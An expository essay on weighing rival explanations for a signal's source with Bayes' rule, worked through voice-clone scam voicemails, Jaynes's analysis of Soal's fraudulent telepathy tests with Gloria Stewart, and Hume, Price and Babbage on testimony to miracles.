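# Identifying the true source of an unusual signal when several agents could have produced it

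## Rival explanations of a signal and how to weigh them

Source attribution is the task of working out who or what produced a signal, meaning an event or message whose origin is in question. It arises when someone may be posing as someone else, or when chance or faulty equipment can produce something that looks like a message. Examples come from telepathy experiments, religious testimony, radio astronomy, wartime intelligence, computer security and the study of AI systems. In all of these fields, the basic method is to list the possible sources, judge how plausible each one was before the signal arrived, and assess how well each explains the signal. Most of the difficulty comes from sources that would produce the same signal and from sources that nobody listed.

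### A voicemail in a familiar voice

Suppose a mother misses a call from an unfamiliar number and finds a voicemail. A voice that sounds like her daughter's explains that she has lost her wallet, asks for money and promises to ring again. Several kinds of source could lie behind it:

- The claimed sender, the agent from whom the signal seems to come. Here that is the daughter, on a borrowed phone.
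- An impostor, who produces the signal so that the mother will credit it to the daughter. According to the FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission, a scammer can imitate a relative with a voice-cloning program and a short audio clip, perhaps one posted online.
- A mundane mechanism, an ordinary cause with no intent to deceive. Somebody else's daughter misdialled, and on a poor recording the two voices sound alike.
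- Something the mother has not thought of.

The sources an investigator considers make up her hypothesis space. The last entry is the catch-all, the hypothesis that the true source is not on her list.

People can lose money by misidentifying the source of a signal. CNN's *AI 'voice cloning' scams are on the rise* reports that Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, sent thousands of dollars after a call in what sounded like her daughter's voice. Only then did she call her daughter, who answered right away from work. Del Mastro now suspects the call was an AI-generated hoax.

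People tend to confuse three questions in such cases: whether the event happened, who or what produced it, and why. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* includes an example. A user of the social network X described a call in their wife's voice, asking for a credit card to pay for gas, while she was at home. Some readers on Reddit doubted that the call had happened. If it did, the wife did not make it, but it remains unclear who did and whether the caller used generative AI or a live voice filter. Theft is the obvious guess about the motive, but it is unconfirmed.

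Evidence on one of these questions often has no bearing on the others. A phone log can establish that somebody rang at ten past three but not who it was, since callers can fake the number that appears on the screen, as CNN notes. Knowing that the caller was the daughter doesn't settle why she rang. She may have lost her wallet, or she may want the money for something she would rather not mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists lies, error and poor expression among the hazards of taking anyone's word, and all of these remain possible after the speaker has been correctly identified. The FTC advises people to ring the relative on a number they know is right and then ask whether the relative is really in trouble. When an event is known only from other people's accounts, how confident we can be that it happened at all depends partly on how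 independent those accounts are.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine what an observer believed beforehand with what a signal adds. For two rival sources, A and B, and a signal E, it can take this form:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The odds of A against B after the signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior probability, P(A), is the probability of A before the observer takes the signal into account, and the posterior probability, P(A | E), is the probability of A afterward. The likelihood, P(E | A), is the probability of the signal if A were the true source.

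The numbers in this version of the voicemail example are invented. Before playing the message, which came from an unfamiliar number, the mother assigns a prior probability of 0.989 to a misdirected call, 0.01 to her daughter, and 0.001 to an impostor. A misdirected call would produce this particular message, in this voice, about one time in a million. The daughter and a competent impostor would each produce it half the time.

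| Source | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mundane mechanism | 0.989 | 0.000001 | 0.000000989 | 0.0002 |
| Claimed sender | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.909 |
| Impostor | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.091 |

Dividing each product by the sum of all three, about 0.0055, gives the posteriors. The odds of daughter against misdirected call started at roughly 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of 500,000 raises them to about 5,000 to 1 in the daughter's favour, which all but rules out a misdirected call.

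The odds of daughter against impostor started at 10 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the odds stay at 10 to 1.

Making the message stranger does not help. If a misdirected call would produce it only once in a billion times, the daughter's posterior rises only from 0.9089 to 0.9091, because the extra strangeness only makes a misdirected call less likely, and its probability was already close to zero. Strangeness alone therefore cannot identify a sender whom someone else can imitate. The mother may well feel more certain that it was her daughter, since the probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.909, but she has learned nothing that distinguishes her daughter from a good imitation.

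Evidence that is equally compatible with two theories leaves them in whatever order one ranked them beforehand. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) discusses a passage in which the philosopher of science Karl Popper illustrated this with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation, which he took to be equally compatible with the evidence of 1917. Popper, who rejected the idea that theories earn support by becoming more probable, saw the unchanged ranking as a defect of the method. In the mother's case, it seems to describe her position accurately.

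The results in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) suggest that equal likelihoods are nearly realistic for a cloned voice. In the study, 304 listeners heard pairs of short clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs from one real speaker, 83.3% of pairs in which one clip was a commercial AI clone, and 11.1% of pairs from two different people with similar voices. If those medians serve as rough likelihoods, a matching voice favours the real person over a similar-sounding stranger by 9 to 1, but over a clone by only 1.2 to 1. The mother's odds of 10 to 1 would become 12 to 1.

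Asking directly whether a voice is real does a little better. A separate group of 300 listeners classified 67.4% of real clips and 60.8% of clones correctly, so a verdict of "real" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Unlike a mother hearing her daughter, these listeners did not know the speakers personally. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises the possibility that clones that fool strangers may be less convincing to partners and friends. The ratio could be a good deal higher than 1.7 for close relatives, although the distress and hurry of these calls presumably lower it.

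Evidence that the daughter could produce and an impostor could not would shift the odds, whereas surprise at the voicemail does not. When someone posing as Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, called an executive at the company in 2024, the executive asked which book Vigna had recently recommended to him. The caller could not answer, and the attempt failed, according to TechRadar. Suppose the daughter would answer a question like that correctly 95% of the time and an impostor 5% of the time. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises the odds that the voicemail came from the daughter from 10 to 1 to 190 to 1. A wrong answer lowers them to 10 to 19, making an impostor more likely.

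The priors are also somewhat suspect. The 10 to 1 ratio left at the end of the calculation is the same invented number that went in at the start, and published figures don't help much in replacing it. The mother needs to know what share of messages like hers come from impostors. CNN cites an FBI total of more than $893 million lost to AI-related scams in a year, but that figure measures money, not messages, and includes phishing and romance scams.

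### When the list may be incomplete

A likelihood of one in a million is not enough by itself to refute a hypothesis. *The Ghost of Statistics Past*, an essay on probability, illustrates this with a coin. A fair coin gives 20 heads in a row with a probability just under one in a million, and it gives any particular sequence of 12 heads and 8 tails with exactly the same probability. The essay starts from 11 equally probable hypotheses about the coin, with the chance of heads running from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. After 20 heads, the probability that the coin is fair drops from 1 in 11 to less than one in a million. After the mixed sequence, it rises to just over 1 in 4. The results differ because one hypothesis, a coin that always lands heads, makes 20 heads certain, while none makes the mixed sequence much more probable than a fair coin does.

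The probability of a misdirected call likewise fell to 0.0002 only because the mother had listed two other sources that make the message likely. If she had listed only misdirected calls, their probability would have stayed at 1, however unlikely the coincidence. Her conclusion therefore depends on which sources she thought to list, and the obvious remedy is to add the catch-all.

The catch-all has no definite likelihood. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, use a version of Bayes' theorem that gives a single hypothesis an outright probability, and one of its terms is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. In the daughter's case, this is the probability of the voicemail given that she did not leave it, which nobody can calculate without knowing everything else that might have left it.

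Statisticians debated how to account for explanations missing from the list in a discussion published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reprints. George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if the list covers every possibility, and that no list ever does. Leonard Savage replied that one can always add "something else" to the list. He granted that the likelihood under "something else" would be vague, but thought the scheme workable as long as one could believe in good faith that "something else" was improbable. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley argued that a posterior describes only the hypotheses proposed so far, on the condition that there is nothing new, and that a brilliant new hypothesis can be added when someone proposes it. He was content to reserve a small probability, ε, for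 that possibility. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1.

The voicemail suggests that Savage's condition is too weak. Let the mother set aside 0.01 for the catch-all and scale her other priors down to fit. One per cent is improbable by most standards. But if the unknown source could not have produced the message, the daughter's posterior stays at 0.91, and if it was certain to produce the message, hers falls to 0.32. Anything in between is possible. The reserve matters this much because the signal has wiped out the 0.989 that went to misdirected calls, leaving the catch-all to stand beside sources whose priors came to only 0.011. A reserve that is tiny beside the whole list can be large beside what the signal leaves standing. Lindley's reading is the safer one: the 0.909 is conditional on the list being complete, and the mother should say so when she quotes it. (Another participant,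 Egon Pearson, suggested that people start out knowing this and forget it once they reach the answer.)

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues against the idea that nothing sensible can be put in the catch-all's place. In her example, someone is given a wrapped book and has thought of novels and poetry but has never heard of short stories. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems, without being able to say what. One can know things about the catch-all without knowing what is in it. This seems right, and it applies to the mother, who may know that her phone company is unreliable or that fraudsters change their methods every year. Such knowledge gives her a reason to make the reserve larger or smaller, but not a precise likelihood. There may be less of it in a case like the 2019 radio signal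 from the direction of the star Proxima Centauri, whose cause may be something nobody has yet conceived.

Now suppose the mother thinks of a fourth source. Last summer her daughter lost her wallet on holiday and left a message from a hotel phone, and the network may have delivered it a year late. In that case the daughter did speak those words, but nobody sent them today. This is also an ordinary cause, but the one-in-a-million figure doesn't cover it, because the mother calculated that figure for misdirected calls. Even if she rules out every ordinary cause on her list, one she hasn't listed could still explain the message.

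If the late delivery gets the whole reserve of 0.01, which is generous, and a likelihood of 0.5, the posteriors become 0.479 for the late delivery, 0.474 for a fresh message from the daughter and 0.047 for an impostor. With a prior of 0.001, and the rest of the reserve left out of the calculation, the late delivery would reach only 0.08 and the fresh message from the daughter would stay at 0.83. In both versions, the odds of the daughter against an impostor remain 10 to 1. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes this procedure, which Lindley called "extending the conversation", in which the new model receives some of the probability and the ratios among the old models do not change.

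Philosophers disagree about whether those ratios should always stay fixed, as de Canson notes, and voice cloning offers a reason for doubt. A mother who has never heard of it might assume that an impostor would have to be a gifted mimic, and so give the impostor a likelihood of 0.005, which puts her daughter ahead by 1,000 to 1. When she learns that software can copy a voice, she realizes she had misjudged what an impostor can do, and the ratio falls to 10 to 1. She adds no new explanation to her list, because "impostor" was already on it.

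The voicemail may count in favour of an explanation that the mother thought up to account for it. One objection is that she already knows the message arrived, so its probability is now 1 whatever she supposes, and it can no longer raise the probability of any hypothesis. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) answers that the proper comparison is between rival hypotheses, and that old evidence can favour a new one in that comparison. The same work warns that someone who builds a hypothesis around known evidence may overestimate how probable it made that evidence. For example, "The network delivered an old message late" is a reasonable hypothesis, but "The network delivered this message, on this day, at ten past three" has a likelihood of 1 only because the mother included the evidence in the hypothesis. An accusation of deceit can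 be adjusted to fit awkward evidence in the same way, which is a problem for anyone judging the card-guessing scores of the claimed telepath Gloria Stewart.

Details tailored to fit the signal must lower an explanation's prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes an exact penalty. It starts from a class of hypotheses wide enough to contain any reasonable one, so that formally none has to be added later, and gives each hypothesis H a prior of 2^−K(H), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies H. Every extra bit of detail halves the prior. No general procedure can compute K, however, so the mother has to judge for herself how much of her new explanation she copied from the voicemail.

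## The card-guessing scores of Gloria Stewart

*Modern experiments in telepathy* (Soal and Bateman, 1954) described years of tests in which Gloria Stewart tried to name cards she could not see. Samuel Soal taught mathematics in London, and Frederick Bateman was his former student. Stewart scored far better than chance could explain, and the book presented her results as evidence of telepathy, the direct passing of information from one mind to another. The physicist E. T. Jaynes later used her score to explain how a reader could rule out chance and still not believe in telepathy.

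Jaynes begins *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his probability textbook, by saying that he did not observe the experiment and cannot say whether it took place or whether the data were sound. He can confirm only that somebody published a report. The signal is therefore the report, and telepathy is one of several things that could have produced it.

### How Stewart made her guesses

Soal had developed the usual procedure during the war with another subject, Basil Shackleton. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* describes it. Soal prepared a random list of digits from 1 to 5. One experimenter, generally Soal himself in Stewart's tests, sat across a table from a second person, the agent, with a screen between them. The agent had five animal pictures in a row, which she had shuffled so that only she knew their order. The experimenter called for a guess and held the next digit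 up to a hole in the screen. A 2 meant the second picture was the target. The guesser, in an adjoining room with the door open, wrote down a letter for an animal. After 50 guesses, the other experimenter brought in the guess sheet, and the two of them converted the letters into digits and counted the hits.

The shuffling was a sensible precaution. The experimenter's voice could not give the animal away, because he didn't know which one it was.

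With five pictures, a guesser relying on luck should be right one time in five. Jaynes gives Stewart's totals as 9,410 hits in 37,100 guesses, or 25.36%. Chance would give 7,420 hits, with a standard deviation of √(37,100 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 77, so her score was 1,990 hits, or 25.8 standard deviations, above chance. The Psi Encyclopedia lists over 33,000 guesses under the customary set-up, so Jaynes's total may include tests under other conditions. Her advantage of about five extra hits per hundred guesses was small, and is remarkable only because it lasted for so many guesses.

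Soal also had a reputation as a sceptic. He had spent years testing people without success and had openly scorned J. B. Rhine's card-guessing experiments in America. According to The Skeptic's *From the archive*, a colleague then urged him to compare his old, discarded guesses with the cards just before and just after the intended ones. By that measure, two people, Shackleton and Stewart, had scored well above chance. This was weak evidence, because scoring old data in enough different ways will eventually produce high scores by luck. But luck of that kind could not explain the long series of new guesses that followed. When the psychologist Ray Hyman reviewed the criticisms in 1957, he thought that none except the accusation of fraud offered a plausible alternative to telepathy.

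### Telepathy against chance alone

Jaynes first compares just two hypotheses. Under chance, C, each guess has a probability of 0.2 of being right, independently of the others. Under telepathy, T, the probability is 0.2536, the rate Stewart achieved. If q is the probability of a hit, the binomial distribution gives the probability of exactly r hits in n guesses:

P(E | q) = n! / (r! (n − r)!) × q^r × (1 − q)^(n − r)

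For chance this comes to roughly 10^−139. As with the coin tosses, a tiny likelihood proves little by itself, and even telepathy at precisely the right strength gives 9,410 hits a probability of only 0.0048. What counts is the likelihood ratio, in which the factorials cancel:

P(E | T) / P(E | C) = (0.2536 / 0.2)^9,410 × (0.7464 / 0.8)^27,690 ≈ 10^136

Each hit multiplies the odds of telepathy by about 1.27, and each miss multiplies them by about 0.93. Over 37,100 guesses the hits win by an enormous margin. (Jaynes warns against taking a short cut through the bell curve here. So far from the average, the usual normal approximation would overstate the ratio by more than eight orders of magnitude.)

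To turn this into a probability, Jaynes needs a prior for telepathy. *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), the chapter containing the section, takes its method from the statistician I. J. Good, who measured the strength of a belief by asking what imaginary evidence would overturn it. Suppose a guesser must be either lucky or a perfect telepath. Someone who becomes undecided only after about 14 correct guesses in a row must have started with odds against telepathy of about 5^14, or several billion, to one. Jaynes puts his own prior for extrasensory perception (ESP) at −100 decibels, a logarithmic way of writing 1 in 10 billion.

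That hardly matters against a factor of 10^136, and the posterior odds are about 10^126 to 1 in favour of telepathy. Jaynes says an ESP researcher who does this calculation will be angry and dismayed that other people still refuse to believe in telepathy.

T's success rate of 0.2536 comes from the data T is supposed to explain, which favors T. Correcting for this changes very little. If telepathy could have given Stewart any success rate from 0.2 to 1, with no rate more probable than another, T's average likelihood is about 140 times lower, and the ratio drops from 10^136 to 10^134.

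### Adding error and deception

According to Jaynes, the calculation would be valid if telepathy and chance were the only possible explanations for the report. He therefore adds the explanations that readers will think of even if the experimenters dismiss them. Somebody may have made mistakes in the records. Stewart may have cheated for fun with a small mirror that nobody noticed, or the experimenters may have left out her bad days. The whole report may be fabricated. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", a term that covers both impostors and mundane mechanisms such as honest mistakes, because for his purposes it doesn't matter who was fooled or whether anyone meant to fool them.

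With k deception hypotheses, D₁ to Dₖ, Bayes' rule gives:

P(T | E) = P(T) P(E | T) / [P(T) P(E | T) + P(C) P(E | C) + Σ P(Dᵢ) P(E | Dᵢ)]

The sum runs over all k deceptions. For telepathy to come anywhere near certainty, its own term must be much larger than the rest of the denominator:

P(T) P(E | T) ≫ P(C) P(E | C) + Σ P(Dᵢ) P(E | Dᵢ)

The chance term is so small that it drops out. Jaynes then supposes that a deception could produce the reported score about as easily as real telepathy could. The likelihoods cancel, which leaves a condition on the priors alone:

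P(T) ≫ Σ P(Dᵢ)

For the report to convince a reader of telepathy, the reader must already have thought telepathy much more probable than every kind of error and deceit put together. Jaynes thinks each kind is by itself more probable than telepathy, and that one could list perhaps 100 of them without being far-fetched. Even if each of the 100 were only as probable as telepathy, telepathy would have a posterior probability of 1 in 101.

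A more realistic prior for deception makes things much worse for telepathy. Let telepathy have Jaynes's 1 in 10 billion, and let all the deceptions together have 1 in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. Suppose too that Stewart scored at a steady 25.36% and that any deception would have produced the same rate. The posteriors then change as the guesses accumulate:

| Guesses | Likelihood ratio against chance | Chance | All deception | Telepathy |
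|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 816 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 in 20 million |
| 1,632 | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1 in 10 million |
| 37,100 | about 10^136 | about 10^−133 | 0.9999999 | 1 in 10 million |

The first 1,600 or so guesses nearly rule out chance, and almost all of its probability shifts to deception. The other 35,000 guesses make chance even less probable but don't change the odds of deception against telepathy, which are 10 million to 1 in every row. The mother with the voicemail was in the same position once she had dismissed a misdirected call, although her odds favoured the daughter.

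Assuming equal likelihoods overstates how well some of the deceptions on Jaynes's list explain Stewart's scores. Innocent copying errors would have had to turn about one miss in 15 into a hit, with almost none going the other way, and honest mistakes are rarely so one-sided. If Stewart had made 400 guesses a day by luck alone, the experimenters would have had to discard about the worst 99 days in every 100 to reach her average. Discarding smaller batches would have been far more effective. Score sheets held columns of 25 guesses, and someone who threw away every column with fewer than five hits, about 42% of them, would be left with an average of 25.4%, almost exactly Stewart's rate. But Bateman, who took the score sheets home to check, would presumably have noticed so many gaps.

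Fabrication and skilled cheating, however, can produce any score the cheat wants. Jaynes's conclusion still holds, because it requires only one form of deception that fits the data and has a higher prior probability than telepathy.

He admits that the model is also naive in treating the guesses as independent. Anyone who saw the success rate stay above 20% for a few hundred guesses would suspect some lasting cause and expect the high rate to continue. He says a better model would alter the numbers, but not enough to change the conclusion.

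### Whether sensational results backfire

Jaynes goes further and says that the evidence ESP researchers offer to persuade people "has the opposite effect on our state of belief", so that reports of sensational data defeat their own purpose. Read literally, this is wrong in the worked example. The sceptic's probability for telepathy rises a thousandfold, from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million, and a better score never lowers it anywhere in the table.

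What the example does have is a ceiling. However extreme the score, telepathy cannot rise above

P(T) / (P(T) + Σ P(Dᵢ))

as long as the deceptions predict the data equally well. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the two priors, which is where the ESP researcher and the sceptic really disagree. Somebody who gives telepathy 1 in a million and deception 1 in 1,000 ends up at about 1 in 1,000. If both start at 1 in 1,000, the report takes telepathy to one half. No number of further guesses under the same conditions would bring these people any closer together.

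Given the priors in the table, the probability of telepathy falls only if deception makes the report more than 1,000 times as probable as telepathy does. Stewart's total cannot provide a ratio that large. Telepathy at 25.36% gives the total a probability of 0.0048, so even a fraud certain to produce exactly 9,410 hits would make it only about 210 times as probable. Other facts might favor deception strongly enough, such as a power that works only when one particular man holds the list.

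Jaynes's explanation of his claim is more careful than the claim itself. The less probable the data are without either ESP or deception, he writes, the more strongly people come to believe in deception. This agrees with the table, in which deception climbs from 0.001 to 0.9999999. What a sensational report damages is trust in the person who made it. He credits the observation to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, whose essay on probability of 1814 has a long chapter on testimony. Laplace held that people who tell of miracles reduce the belief they hope to inspire, because the telling makes it very probable that they are mistaken or lying. (David Hume's argument about miracles is a close relative.)

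An unbelievable report can also lower belief in the phenomenon itself, if that belief already rested on the same person's word. In the 1920s Soal published an account of séances in which an old school friend, Gordon Davis, seemed to speak after his death. Davis turned out to be alive, and psychical researchers have often cited the case as evidence that a medium's messages need not come from the dead. According to Psi Encyclopedia, people began to question Soal's account once they learned of fraud in his telepathy experiments. If a reader's belief in telepathy depended on Soal's earlier reports, an unbelievable new one could well weaken it, which would be the opposite effect in Jaynes's literal sense.

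### What investigators found in Soal's records

Jaynes's calculation makes deception almost certain, but it doesn't identify which kind, because it adds together the probabilities of different kinds, including Stewart using a mirror to see the cards and Soal altering the records. Telling these two apart took several decades and a different kind of evidence.

The first accusation concerned Shackleton's tests. In 1960 it became known that Gretl Albert, the agent at one session, had said she saw Soal changing 1s into 4s or 5s on the score sheets. In 1974 two critics reported odd patterns in the data that fitted her story, while members of the Society for Psychical Research defended him. The original sheets were not available. When an American psychologist asked to see one in 1956, Soal replied that he had lost the records on a train.

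However, one of Soal's own safeguards had preserved the contents. During the Shackleton tests, handwritten copies of the completed sheets went by post to C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher. In 1978 the statistician Betty Markwick examined those copies with a computer (work also described in Psi Encyclopedia's *Betty Markwick*). She found that the supposedly random targets contained repeated sequences of up to 25 digits, which would hardly ever happen in a random list. Some repeats had an extra digit in the middle, and these extra digits almost always matched Shackleton's guesses. An accidental copying slip would match only about one time in five. Soal had probably left gaps, or digits that were easy to alter, and filled in hits once he knew what Shackleton had guessed.

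Markwick's 1978 findings were about Shackleton and are not direct evidence about Stewart's 9,410 hits. But they make it far more probable that Soal also cheated with Stewart, since he used a similar method with her and generally held the target list himself. The Society for Psychical Research's *Dr Soal* calls Markwick's critique devastating, though it also describes Soal's experiments as the most impressive evidence for telepathy ever produced in the UK.

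Direct evidence about Stewart came much later, from her records in the Society's archives. In 2000 the psychical researcher Donald West asked Markwick to help him study them, and the two published the results in 2018. Most of the score sheets, and nearly all the guess sheets, turned out to be altered copies. Digits written on one sheet had left dents in the next, as happens when someone writes out a stack of copies on a single pad. Some sheets were dated 1950 instead of 1940, and some of the witnesses' signatures were crude imitations. When Bateman was shown one of the copies, he said his signature on it was a forgery.

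Markwick found obvious changes to the targets on the few original score sheets, but these did not affect the total score. Soal apparently made them to hide a flaw in his random list, which had too few repeated digits. Markwick also noticed subtler oddities in the ink and alignment of some digits that counted as hits. She proposed that Soal swapped in false guess sheets during the sessions, with guesses chosen to fit the places where he had left target digits faint or easy to change. This explanation is a reconstruction, but West independently picked out the odd digits on a sample of the sheets.

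The results of four sessions fit less well. Stewart guessed from Antwerp while the agents were in London, and her scores were again highly significant. The sheets from those sessions look genuine. But she posted her guesses to Soal, who took the envelopes to Bateman apparently unopened. Soal could have steamed them open first and rearranged the pencilled codes on his own score sheets, so the sheets' apparent authenticity is only weak evidence against fraud.

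Proof of fraud removes the reason for thinking that Stewart had telepathic powers, though it does not prove that she lacked them. If Soal's alterations account for the score, it would have been much the same whether or not she could read minds, so a sceptic's probability for her telepathy returns to roughly its original 1 in 10 billion. Psi Encyclopedia presents both Stewart and Shackleton as Soal's victims.

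### Can such a sceptic ever learn?

Jaynes writes that this kind of experiment could never convince him of Stewart's powers. That sounds dogmatic, and an honest researcher with a real telepath could reasonably object. If a sceptic can always add another possible deception to the explanations he considers, a perfect score will not change his belief any more than a poor one would.

Jaynes gives telepathy a nonzero probability, and says he could be persuaded of it if the total probability of deception, in the reader's mind, fell below that of telepathy. On the illustrative figures, this would take evidence that favours telepathy over deception by more than 10 million to 1. That requirement is large but finite. More guesses counted by Soal would not help to meet it, but each success on a test that a cheat would probably fail would help somewhat.

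Jaynes's first example of educated people changing their minds is the meteorite. In Laplace's youth, they dismissed stones from the sky as ignorant folklore, partly because anyone who knew mechanics found the idea preposterous. Then, in 1803, stones fell at L'Aigle in France, and Jean-Baptiste Biot and other scientists studied the fragments. Educated people, including Laplace, changed their minds. The example supports Jaynes, but it also shows that his kind of reasoning can lead people to reject a true claim, since the educated had sound reasons for disbelieving in meteorites before 1803.

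Jaynes's second example comes from his own work with G. L. Bretthorst. In the late 1980s they applied Bayesian methods to signals whose frequency or strength changes over time, such as the fading signals in nuclear magnetic resonance. The resolution they got and reported was orders of magnitude better than the standard technique's. Jaynes believes their colleagues would have adopted the method at once if they had claimed an improvement of 50%. Instead, their colleagues found it easier to believe that the two were charlatans. Jaynes and Bretthorst published many worked analyses and gave away their programs so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves, and it won acceptance.

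Invented numbers show why that worked when repeating the claim would not have. Suppose a colleague thinks it ten times more probable that the two men are charlatans than that their method is so good. An announcement is equally likely either way, so it leaves the odds at 10 to 1 against. Now suppose he runs the program on his own data, where the inventors have no opportunity to tamper with the result. A worthless method would look that good one time in 100, and a sound one nearly always would. One success brings the odds to 10 to 1 in favour, and a second, on unrelated data and equally safe from tampering, brings them to 1,000 to 1.

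Soal's critics had much less opportunity to test his subjects. K. M. Goldney, his co-worker in the Shackleton tests, tried to persuade him to let other experimenters test Shackleton, generally without success. Denys Parsons did test him, and a later analyst found a significant result on one occasion in Parsons's data. When Goldney organized new tests in 1960, Shackleton scored at chance. J. G. Pratt, the only other experimenter to test Stewart, also found nothing. These failures are limited evidence of fraud, because Stewart had reportedly lost her ability long before Pratt met her, and failure is about as likely if a subject's ability has faded as if the earlier results were fraudulent. But if the ability has always faded before other experimenters test it, they cannot obtain the successes needed to overcome a sceptic's doubts.

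The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects to putting experimental flaws into a prior. Her blog post *Statistics and ESP research (Diaconis)* presents a 1978 paper by Persi Diaconis, a statistician and professional magician who had observed many ESP experiments. Diaconis argued that when controls are loose, nobody should take simple chance seriously as an explanation, so rejecting it is of little interest. Mayo thinks the useful background knowledge is the list of specific flaws and tricks, and that investigators should check for each one directly. For example, if someone might have switched the film in a psychic photograph, they should keep him away from the film and see what happens. A commenter on the post, defending Jaynes's approach, replied that such checks are probably a good approximation to the full calculation.

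The Soal case partly supports both Mayo and Jaynes. West and Markwick caught Soal in the way Mayo recommends, by examining ink, paper and repeated digits. Arithmetic on the total score could not have exposed him. A reader in 1954 could not inspect the sheets, but Jaynes's formula explains why that reader could reasonably withhold belief for the 24 years before Markwick's paper without being able to identify the trick. The formula would have supported the same disbelief if Soal had been honest. Jaynes accepts this, and considers it the lasting lesson of the affair that people who reason correctly may disbelieve someone who is telling the truth.

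## Several witnesses to an unlikely event

Jaynes would not accept telepathy from one published report, since deception could explain the report equally well. Philosophers have argued about the same difficulty since the eighteenth century, usually using testimony to a miracle as the example. Several people may claim to have seen the same miracle. Their reports are independent if, given whether the miracle happened, one report makes another no more likely. Independent reports can together outweigh an enormous improbability, even when the witnesses are mediocre. But if the witnesses all got the story from one person, their reports may be worth little more than that person's word.

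### Hume's maxim

*Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* (Lydia McGrew, 2012) quotes a passage from the philosopher David Hume's "Of Miracles" (1748) in which someone tells Hume that a dead man has come back to life. Hume asks whether it is more probable that the speaker is deceiving him or has been deceived, or that the event happened. He will "always reject the greater miracle", so he will believe the speaker only if false testimony would be a greater miracle than the event.

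Let M be the miracle and T the testimony to it. One natural reading of the maxim is that the miracle is more probable than not only if

P(M) × P(T | M) > P(not M) × P(T | not M)

The left side is the probability that the man revived and the witness said so. The right side is the probability that he stayed dead and the witness said so anyway. On this reading, the maxim follows directly from Bayes' rule, and nobody who accepts the rule can object to it. (The philosopher John Earman, one of Hume's harshest critics, thinks Hume's principles turn out to be empty or wrong once somebody spells them out.)

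Hume's critics mostly object to his further claim that no testimony to a miracle will ever pass the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior probability of the revival is 1 in a billion. If it happened, the witness would certainly report it, and if it didn't, there is 1 chance in 10,000 that he would report it anyway. His testimony raises the probability to about 1 in 100,000. Hume would be right to disbelieve him, but the testimony has still made the revival 10,000 times more probable. McGrew insists on this difference between raising a probability and raising it above one half. A low prior doesn't by itself make a report worthless, even if the event remains improbable after the report.

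Philosophers disagree about the size of the prior. J. L. Mackie, who broadly defended Hume, thought that people who already believe in a god can treat a miracle as a serious possibility, while for an atheist or agnostic some fault in the testimony will always be much more likely than a miracle. Hume had other arguments too, including one based on the competing miracles of rival religions.

### Price's lottery and Babbage's witnesses

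Richard Price, the Welsh minister who had prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication, replied to Hume in his own *Four Dissertations* of 1767. He pointed out that people constantly believe reports of events that were very improbable beforehand. Any particular lottery result is extremely unlikely before the draw, yet an ordinary person's word is enough to convince us that it happened.

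The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper prints the wrong winning number 1% of the time, with every wrong number equally likely. If ticket 297 won, the paper prints 297 with a probability of 0.99. If another ticket won, the probability is only about 1 in 100 million, because the paper would have to make a mistake and then happen to print 297. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 by the likelihood ratio of about 99 million gives posterior odds of about 99 to 1. The probability that ticket 297 won is therefore about 99%, which matches the paper's overall accuracy.

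Now suppose that a ticket holder says he has won, and that 1% of losers would say the same. The prior is again one in a million, but the probability that he won is only about 1 in 10,000. The newspaper's errors are spread over a million numbers, whereas all the lying ticket holders make the same false claim. Price's example shows that a low prior isn't enough to discredit a report, but a miracle seems closer to the ticket holder's case, because people who invent a marvel don't choose it at random from a million equally interesting stories.

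McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, similarly argues that a witness's credibility often falls when he reports something improbable, but not when the outcome is improbable only because it is so specific, as with the winning number in a fair lottery.

Charles Babbage, the designer of early mechanical computers, considered several witnesses in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* in the 1830s. He argued that if independent witnesses tell the truth more often than not, there is always some number of them whose joint falsehood would be more improbable than the miracle. Hume's test could then be passed by finding enough witnesses. If L is the likelihood ratio for one witness, P(T | M) / P(T | not M), and n witnesses agree, then

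posterior odds = prior odds × Lⁿ

The witness in the earlier example has an L of 10,000. A second witness like him raises the odds in favour of the miracle to 1 to 10, and a third raises them to 1,000 to 1. Even if L is only 2, about 30 witnesses bring a one-in-a-billion event to even odds.

However, general truthfulness is not quite the right condition, because a man may be honest about prices and the weather and still be as likely to announce a miracle when none has occurred as when one has. His L for miracles would then be 1, and the testimony of a thousand people like him would provide no evidence of a miracle.

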